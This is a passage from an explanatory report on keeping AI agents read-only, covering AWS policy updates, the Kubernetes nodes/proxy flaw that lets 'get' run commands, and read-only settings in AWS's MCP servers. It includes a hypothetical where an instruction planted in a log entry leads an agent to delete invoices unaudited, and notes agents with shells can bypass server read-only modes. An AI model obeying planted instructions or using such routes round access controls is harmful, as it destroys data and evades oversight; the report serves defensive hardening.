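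These decisions also change after an administrator has chosen a policy. ReadOnlyAccess went from version 185, dated 18 May 2026, to version 188 by 21 July. MAMIP, a public archive of AWS's policies, holds 97 versions of it, more than of any other policy. AWS edits its ready-made policies mostly when it launches a service or adds operations to an existing one, and each edit applies to every account that has the policy. Campus Explorer valued these automatic updates because it didn't have to track AWS's changes itself. But they also mean that an agent's account can gain access to a new kind of data without anyone at the firm approving it.

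### Kubernetes and the nodes/proxy permission

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs applications across a group of machines, called nodes. Each application runs in containers, which keep it separate from other applications, and Kubernetes groups containers into pods. Each node runs a program called the kubelet, which manages the containers on that node.

A Kubernetes role pairs a type of resource with verbs such as `get`, `list` and `create`. The `list` verb returns the contents of resources as well as their names, whereas cloud providers distinguish between listing and reading. An account that can list secrets can therefore read the passwords in them, so the built-in `view` role excludes secrets.

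The permission `nodes/proxy` covers most of the kubelet's interface. Monitoring tools need that interface to collect measurements, such as each container's memory usage, but programs can also use it to run commands inside containers. Administrators commonly gave monitoring tools only `get` on `nodes/proxy`, which looks read-only.

In January 2026, security research showed that `get` was enough to run commands in any pod on a node the account could reach over the network. Kubernetes (2026) traces the problem to the way a connection begins:

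1. To run a command in a container, a program can open a WebSocket, a connection that carries data in both directions. Under the WebSocket standard, it has to begin with an HTTP GET request.
2. The kubelet translates GET into the verb `get` and finds that the account has that permission.
3. The program then runs its command over the open connection. Running a command should require `create`, but the kubelet doesn't check again.

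The kubelet authorised a request by the form of its first message rather than by its effect. A host that auto-approves `GET /invoices/1042/remind` makes a similar mistake, but the kubelet's is more serious because the kubelet itself enforces the permission, and no account behind it has narrower rights that could stop the command.

Suppose the accounting firm runs its invoice software on Kubernetes and gives an agent the monitoring tool's account so it can find out why the software is slow. Everyone involved believes the agent can only read measurements. An instruction planted in a log entry could then lead the agent to run a command that deletes invoices through the software's own database connection. The firm might also have trouble finding out what happened. According to *Kubernetes 1.36 quietly buried one of the worst RBAC patterns in production*, commands sent this way bypass Kubernetes's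 audit log and its admission control, a later check that can reject requests.

The Kubernetes project says that the default permissions of dozens of widely used Helm charts, which are installation packages for Kubernetes, carry the risk created by this flaw. That count doesn't measure how many clusters run those packages or how many attacks have occurred.

### The project's response

The Kubernetes Security Team replied to the January report that the behaviour was "working as intended", and did not treat it as a vulnerability to patch. That position is defensible because `nodes/proxy` was always a powerful permission, which the project calls "effectively a node-level superuser capability". An administrator who grants it to a monitoring tool has given away too much, whichever verb they allow. But `get` means reading elsewhere in Kubernetes, and an administrator who chose it over `create` had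 tried to follow the principle of least privilege.

The project is adding narrower permissions so that the broad one is unnecessary. Developers had complained about the broad permission for years, and work on the narrower ones was under way well before the research appeared. The project introduced them as an option in version 1.32, turned them on by default in 1.33 and made them permanent in 1.36, which it announced in April 2026.

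| What a tool needs to read | Permission to grant with `get` |
| --- | --- |
| Measurements | `nodes/metrics` and `nodes/stats` |
| Logs | `nodes/log` |
| The pods on a node | `nodes/pods` |
| Whether the kubelet is healthy | `nodes/healthz` |
| The kubelet's configuration | `nodes/configz` |

A monitoring account with only `nodes/metrics` and `nodes/stats` can't run commands in containers, because neither permission covers the part of the kubelet's interface that runs them. This holds even if the kubelet handles a verb incorrectly.

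Upgrading to version 1.36 protects a cluster only once an administrator has found each account that holds `nodes/proxy`, granted the narrower permissions and removed the old one. To keep existing tools working, the kubelet still accepts `nodes/proxy` when an account lacks one of the newer permissions for pods, health or configuration. `nodes/proxy` also still covers running commands. The project expects the makers of monitoring tools to change their default permissions, and policy software to flag or reject new grants of `nodes/proxy`. It says it may eventually deprecate the use of `nodes/proxy` for monitoring.

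### The read-only option in AWS's API server

AWS publishes an open-source MCP server that lets an agent run AWS CLI commands. Its `READ_OPERATIONS_ONLY` setting is off by default. When an administrator turns it on, the server uses AWS's own access levels to identify operations that change something, and rejects those labelled Write.

AWS says that permissions in IAM, its Identity and Access Management service, "remain the primary security control". The setting works only inside the server, while IAM checks every request that uses the account. As with GitHub's read-only mode, an agent with a shell and the same credentials can bypass the setting.

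The two controls also disagree about what an agent may read. AWS labels the retrieval of a password from Secrets Manager as Read, so the server's option lets it through, whereas ReadOnlyAccess leaves it out:

| Policy on the agent's account | Server's read-only option | Delete an invoice file | Retrieve a password |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full access | Off | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Full access | On | The server refuses | Succeeds |
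| ReadOnlyAccess | Off | AWS refuses | AWS refuses |
| ReadOnlyAccess | On | The server refuses | AWS refuses |

The second row is the dangerous case, because the firm has turned on a setting called read-only and may not check anything else. If the password belongs to a database account that can write, the agent can use that password to change records through another tool.

IAM doesn't protect the computer that runs the server. For example, `aws s3 cp` can download a file from a bucket, which changes nothing at AWS but creates or overwrites a file on the local disk. By default, the server now limits file operations to a single working folder. AWS cautions that this limit applies only to paths given directly in the command, not to files the command refers to in other ways. An operating-system sandbox around the server would cover both cases.

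AWS has a separate server for managing IAM, which can create and delete users' access keys and has its own read-only mode. A community server listed by Glama filters no commands and relies entirely on IAM to restrict them. A narrow account policy makes this design less dangerous, and administrators at least have no second setting to mistake for a security boundary.

### One tool for every operation

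The API server's main tool, `call_aws`, takes a command as text, so no single label fits it, as with `execute_sql`.

*AWS API MCP Server*, a page from PolicyLayer, a third-party company that sells controls for agents, appears to reverse the ratings of two tools. It rates `call_aws`, which runs commands, as a read. It rates `suggest_aws_commands`, which proposes commands, as destructive and recommends blocking it. A firm that followed this advice would block the suggestions but let the agent run up to 60 commands a minute, including deletions if the account permits them.

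AWS also runs a hosted version, the AWS MCP Server, which it describes as a proxy that acts with the user's own IAM credentials. This makes it harder to keep an agent read-only, because an administrator may need permission to delete files for their own work, and the agent would inherit that permission.

IAM can treat an agent's requests differently from those a person makes directly. AWS marks requests that arrive through its hosted MCP servers, and administrators can write policies that apply only to marked requests. In one AWS example, the policy lets an agent read S3 buckets through the server but not delete from them, while the person using the agent can still delete files on AWS's website. An organisation can also use the marker to block every request from these servers across all its accounts.

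This guarantee is externally enforced, but it covers only requests sent through one route. If an agent on the administrator's laptop runs the ordinary command-line program with the same credentials, the request lacks the marker, and AWS treats the deletion as the administrator's own.
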